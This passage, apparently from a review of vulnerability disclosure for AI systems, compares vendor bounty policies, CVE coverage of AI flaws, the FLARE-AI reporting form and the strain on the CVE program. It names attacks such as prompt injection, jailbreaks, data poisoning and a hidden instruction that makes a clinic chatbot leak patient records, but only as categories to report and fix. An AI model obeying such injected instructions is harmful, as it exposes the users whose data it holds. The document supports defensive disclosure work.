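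Deciding who owns a flaw is harder because it may come from the training data, from weights that another company supplied or from the code, and it may be impossible to prove which. An AI bill of materials, a list of the data, models and software in a product, would help narrow the search, but finding a malicious training example doesn't prove that it caused the behavior. A coordinator can sometimes work around this uncertainty, as in the clinic example, but restricting one chatbot's access to records doesn't protect other customers who use the same model.

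The last unresolved problem is that nobody has established the minimum information a report must contain. Readers need enough detail to tell whether an attack would work on their own systems and whether it would matter. For example, a vision system that confuses red with green is far more dangerous in a car than at a supermarket checkout. Ordinary security had a similar gap at first. The CVE program started in 1999, but its companion systems for naming products, classifying weaknesses and scoring severity took formal shape only in the mid-2000s.

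Bieringer and colleagues expect these problems to get worse with AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision. An agent may do harm because of the situation it has reached, without any single malicious input, and it may contain several models, which makes the cause harder to trace.

The phrase "doomed to fail" is too strong for the paper's evidence. The paper argues from how models work rather than from cases in which an adapted process failed, and its body is less certain than its slogan. It cites the SEI report as support for the view that AI vulnerabilities are fundamentally different, but later cites it among efforts to extend the existing process and says it "remains undetermined" whether gradual adaptation can cope.

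They want an independent body to receive reports in confidence, verify them and publish what it safely can. CERT/CC already does much of this, but it depends on US government money. Bieringer and colleagues are wary of giving the job to a national agency, citing MITRE's warning in April 2025 that its US funding for the CVE program was running out. The two camps had already worked together on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which in March 2025 proposed standard flaw reports, bounty programs and coordination centers for flaws affecting many developers. Ghosh, McGregor and McIlvenny were among its many authors.

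## What later evidence says about the points in dispute

Both sides had argued mostly from single cases and from how models work. In 2025, researchers began collecting figures on which flaws AI companies agree to look at, which ones receive CVE identifiers, and how much paperwork a finder faces when one flaw affects several companies.

### What vendors will accept

A vendor's disclosure policy states which vulnerability reports the vendor will consider, and sometimes what it will pay for them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected these policies from 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors' names from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, so the sample represents large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Huawei better than small firms that add someone else's model to a product. They found no way to report a vulnerability to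 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI in their policies.

Those that did mention it disagreed about what counts.

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user isn't authorized to take | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
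| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Among the policies that address each issue, 27% accept jailbreaks, 45% accept harmful output, and 14% accept hallucinations. These are shares of a few policies, not of all 264 vendors. If one more company had accepted hallucinations instead of excluding them, the 14% would have doubled.

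The pattern still fits McIlvenny's claim that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. Vendors reliably accept a flaw when the result is a familiar kind of breach, however the attacker caused it. Of the 33 bounty programs that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws.

The vendors' reasons for exclusion fit the SEI's approach less well. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. Eight vendors wanted proof of harm to security, and seven regarded the behavior as expected. Five objected that they couldn't reproduce such flaws consistently, and two that they couldn't patch them. CERT/CC had met the same difficulties with reproduction and repair but treated them as problems for the parties to work through, whereas some vendors use them as grounds for rejecting vulnerability reports.

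Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups:

- Proactive vendors (46) tell finders how to report AI flaws. Nine of them actively encourage such reports, often with testing guides or a dedicated channel. Another 29 list AI products or flaws under their ordinary rules, and eight direct AI issues to a separate contact that pays nothing.
- Silent vendors (115) accept vulnerability reports but have added nothing about AI.
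- Restrictive vendors (103) either refuse AI reports or have no reporting channel.

The last label is a little misleading, because 96 of the 103 vendors have no channel for reporting any vulnerability, and only seven specifically refuse reports about AI. The lack of AI rules in a policy also doesn't necessarily mean that a vendor refuses such reports. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had no AI rules in its policy but had patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. Another 49 vendors without AI rules receive reports through bounty platforms that have a category for AI flaws. The study covers written policies, so it can't show how often vendors accept reports or fix the flaws, and it leaves out the rules of private bounty programs.

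The most common choice among the proactive vendors was to add AI to their existing rules. But the nine that went further include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, which have more experience with AI flaws than most. Five of the nine run a dedicated channel for AI flaws. This is some evidence that companies find the ordinary process too narrow once they have enough cases, although large companies can also afford more programs of any kind.

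The gap is widest for the social harms that led to Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incidents came from a public database that relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably overstates the share of misinformation and misses security flaws that vendors fixed quietly. Even if the true share of social harms were much smaller, many complaints would still fall outside what most vendors accept.

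In the study, OpenAI was one of the vendors with a separate, unpaid contact. In March 2026, it announced a public bounty program, alongside its security program, for safety and abuse problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Staff from both programs sort the reports and can transfer them between the two. But jailbreaks remain out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns on particular dangers such as biological weapons.

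The program also requires a prompt injection that hijacks someone's AI agent to work at least 50% of the time. This makes reports much easier to check, since an attack at that threshold has only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. It also excludes attacks that seldom work, like the earlier example with a 3% success rate, even though a patient attacker could still use them.

### What a CVE entry can describe

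Once a vendor accepts a flaw, other people need a way to refer to it. The 2020 thought experiment left open whether CVE identifiers could serve this purpose for machine learning. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into three classes. Some agents proposed a label for each entry and others criticized it.

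| Class | Share of entries | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain: traditional flaws in the software that AI products depend on | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI: flaws that allow attacks on the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |

Two thirds of the AI entries were therefore ordinary flaws in AI software, as Lai and Spring would expect. The other third shows that the CVE program can assign identifiers to at least some attacks on AI, and Maugeri noticed more of these entries from 2024 on. These entries average fewer than 170 a year, well below the several hundred model entries that Spring and colleagues had thought manageable, though many probably concern applications rather than models.

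The split is less certain than the decimals make it look, because even a small error rate matters a great deal for a class this rare. If the agents mislabeled one ordinary entry in 200 as adversarial AI, those mistakes would account for about 630 entries, nearly the whole class. The total also depends on what counts as related to AI. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, has 6,086 entries, about three times as many as Maugeri found.

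Maugeri also compared the adversarial entries with a list of attack types from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and found some types poorly represented. Those attacks may be rare outside laboratories, finders may not report them, or nobody may assign them numbers. Counting existing entries can't distinguish between these explanations, and the critics' case depends mainly on flaws that never got an entry.

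The CVE program has been trying to settle which AI vulnerabilities should get identifiers. In October 2025 its AI working group showed the CVE Board (2025) a draft playbook on the question. Prompt injection was one of its main subjects. The group believed that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further and argues that a model should almost never have its own CVE entry. It compares a model manipulated by malicious input to the database in an SQL injection. The database runs the attacker's query as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed the query on. A model likewise computes whatever its weights dictate, so the application should limit who can query it and watch for malicious inputs. NVIDIA would consider an entry for a model only if the model failed at its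 intended job in a way that broke security, and if the entry would help users of that particular model rather than repeat that all models are open to such attacks. The one likely exception is a model deliberately sabotaged through its training data, because people can identify and avoid that specific file.

NVIDIA's rule would answer the question that divided the authors in 2020, since a flaw shared by everything trained with gradient descent would get no entry. It also covers the clinic's chatbot, where the entry would go to the software that let the model open any patient's record. The Cylance case is harder, because the weakness was in the model but the vendor could still ship a patch for it. The rule might still allow an entry for the antivirus product, which would have been enough for customers. It would be less useful to someone who downloads an object-detection model on its own, since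 there is no application to give an entry to until they build one. NVIDIA publishes both models and software, so it has an interest in which of them receive entries.

Assigning a CVE number to a flaw doesn't guarantee that people who rely on the National Vulnerability Database will hear about it. For *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, Ayala and Garcia (2025) gathered 6,427 reports from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in open-source software and now specializes in AI projects. Of the CVE numbers assigned to flaws in AI projects, 44.4% were missing from the database, partly because of a general backlog after NIST stopped taking in entries for a time in 2024.

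Ayala and Garcia also found that developers had fixed 50.5% of the flaws in AI projects, compared with 99.7% in other projects, and concluded that AI flaws are harder to patch. Their preliminary data don't support this well. The most common flaw in the AI projects was path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening files outside its folder, followed by poor access control. Programmers have known how to fix both for decades. The AI reports were also more recent, from September 2023 to February 2025, while the others came from projects with reports from the two years before, so some of the gap may be repairs that hadn't happened yet.

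### One flaw in many products

Someone who finds a flaw that affects models from several companies needs a contact at each one, and the companies may not tell one another. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, examined 12 existing or proposed reporting systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. They found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both.

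The forms also differ greatly in length. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), in the last row, is the system that the paper proposes.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | 4 | 7 | OpenAI's |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Anthropic's |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | Google's |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Any |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | Any |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Any |

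A finder reporting a flaw that affects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would face at least 17 required fields, or 30 to include CERT/CC. Longer forms don't always collect what a developer needs. Most of them record only the model's name or leave other details to free text, although a developer may also need to know the version and whether the finder used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, which a coordinator needs to know to decide how quickly to act.

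Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025, including nine from AI developers and two from CERT/CC. The experts were mostly North American and European. The security researchers among them tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. Because people who send reports wanted short forms and people who receive them wanted detail, the form has a short required core and shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant.

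A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If so, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and stops, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two are whether harm has happened and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. Together they sort the report into one of four types.

| | Someone could use it maliciously | No malicious use |
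|---|---|---|
| Harm has happened | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

If a tester finds that a hidden instruction makes a clinic's chatbot reveal records, and no patient has been harmed, the report describes a vulnerability. An image generator that draws mostly male doctors involves no attacker, so it would be a hazard, or an incident if the user can point to harm. The same form can be used for both reports.

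When the finder names the affected model, FLARE-AI suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report. It sends a machine-readable copy to each one the finder chooses, and doesn't keep the report. Finders can also download the report and submit it themselves.

One possible recipient is VINCE, CERT/CC's own platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University, SEI software engineer Greg Strom built the connection. Staff from CERT/CC and the AISIRT review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. McIlvenny justifies this step by arguing that someone who finds a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors have the same weakness. CERT/CC can check, then issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes to reach those vendors.

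Strom and McIlvenny also co-wrote the paper, along with Ghosh and McGregor from the other side of the dispute. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, including those that break no security policy, so the critics have largely got what they wanted on intake. The SEI has kept its position on security cases, because those reports go into the process it already runs. The dispute is now mostly about what happens to the other reports after they are submitted. An incident database can record the complaint about the doctors, but it doesn't have to judge whether the complaint is sound, and FLARE-AI has no equivalent of the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed.

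Coordination also takes more than sending a report to many companies. In the LeftoverLocals case, automatic delivery might have saved some work at the start, but someone would still have had to chase late replies, such as Apple's, and negotiate a disclosure date. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that attackers would value a collection of unrepaired flaws, which is one reason FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally.

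FLARE-AI also cannot contact companies that nobody knows are affected. There is still no list of which products use which models, a problem since the 2020 paper, and Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through the supply chain to future work. As a partial remedy, Piao and colleagues suggest that companies building on someone else's model should either pass reports on to its developer or tell finders whose model it is. No one has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

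### More reports than people to check them

Coordinators will have to fit this work around a growing number of flaws in ordinary software, because AI tools have made them much easier to find. The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on the subject on July 30, 2026, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Participants strongly agreed that AI had increased their workload, and some described receiving ten times as many reports as before. Many of the reports are duplicates or false alarms. False alarms used to be easy to spot, but now they often look professional, so somebody has to test the claim. Several participants mentioned burnout.

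Vulnerability reports have also become harder to route. Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools find flaws in abandoned projects and in components embedded in other products, where it may be unclear who should assign an identifier. Already overloaded vendors then take longer to confirm the reports they receive. The uncertainty about ownership that complicates AI cases thus occurs in ordinary code as well.

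Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security was less alarmed than others. He argued that the rise in CVE entries partly reflects better reporting, and that only a small fraction of them need urgent action. AI also helps with repairs, and Chris Nims of Capital One reported that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no changes from a human reviewer. The forum's organizers treated their poll as a trial run, and attendees are probably busier with the problem than most people in the field. The evidence shows that many teams are under strain, but not how large the increase is across the field.

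Under the CVE Program's six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, leading AI companies would assign identifiers to flaws they discover in other people's products. They must have a human check each finding and, where feasible, propose a remedy. If the vendor doesn't assign its own identifiers, the AI company may assign one and publish the entry after 72 hours, provided nobody else has done so. For flaws of medium or high severity, it must also follow a documented disclosure process and notify the vendor before going public. The pilot may reduce the numbering work for others, but vendors will still have to confirm and fix the flaws the AI companies find.

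None of this is specific to flaws in AI, and neither is recent government advice. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, came out two weeks before the forum. It is for software manufacturers and online service providers, which would include most AI companies, but it doesn't mention AI. The agencies recommend using a coordinator for complicated cases with many parties, and list industrial control systems, internet-connected devices, medical devices and IT systems as examples of what CISA coordinates. CISA has a separate AI playbook on how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents.

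Most of the July guidance would suit an AI company, including its advice to publish a clear policy, answer finders within a few days and protect them from legal threats. It gives less detail where AI models differ from other software. For example, the agencies advise vendors to let the finder check a repair, but don't say how many failed attempts are enough to confirm it when an attack works only some of the time.
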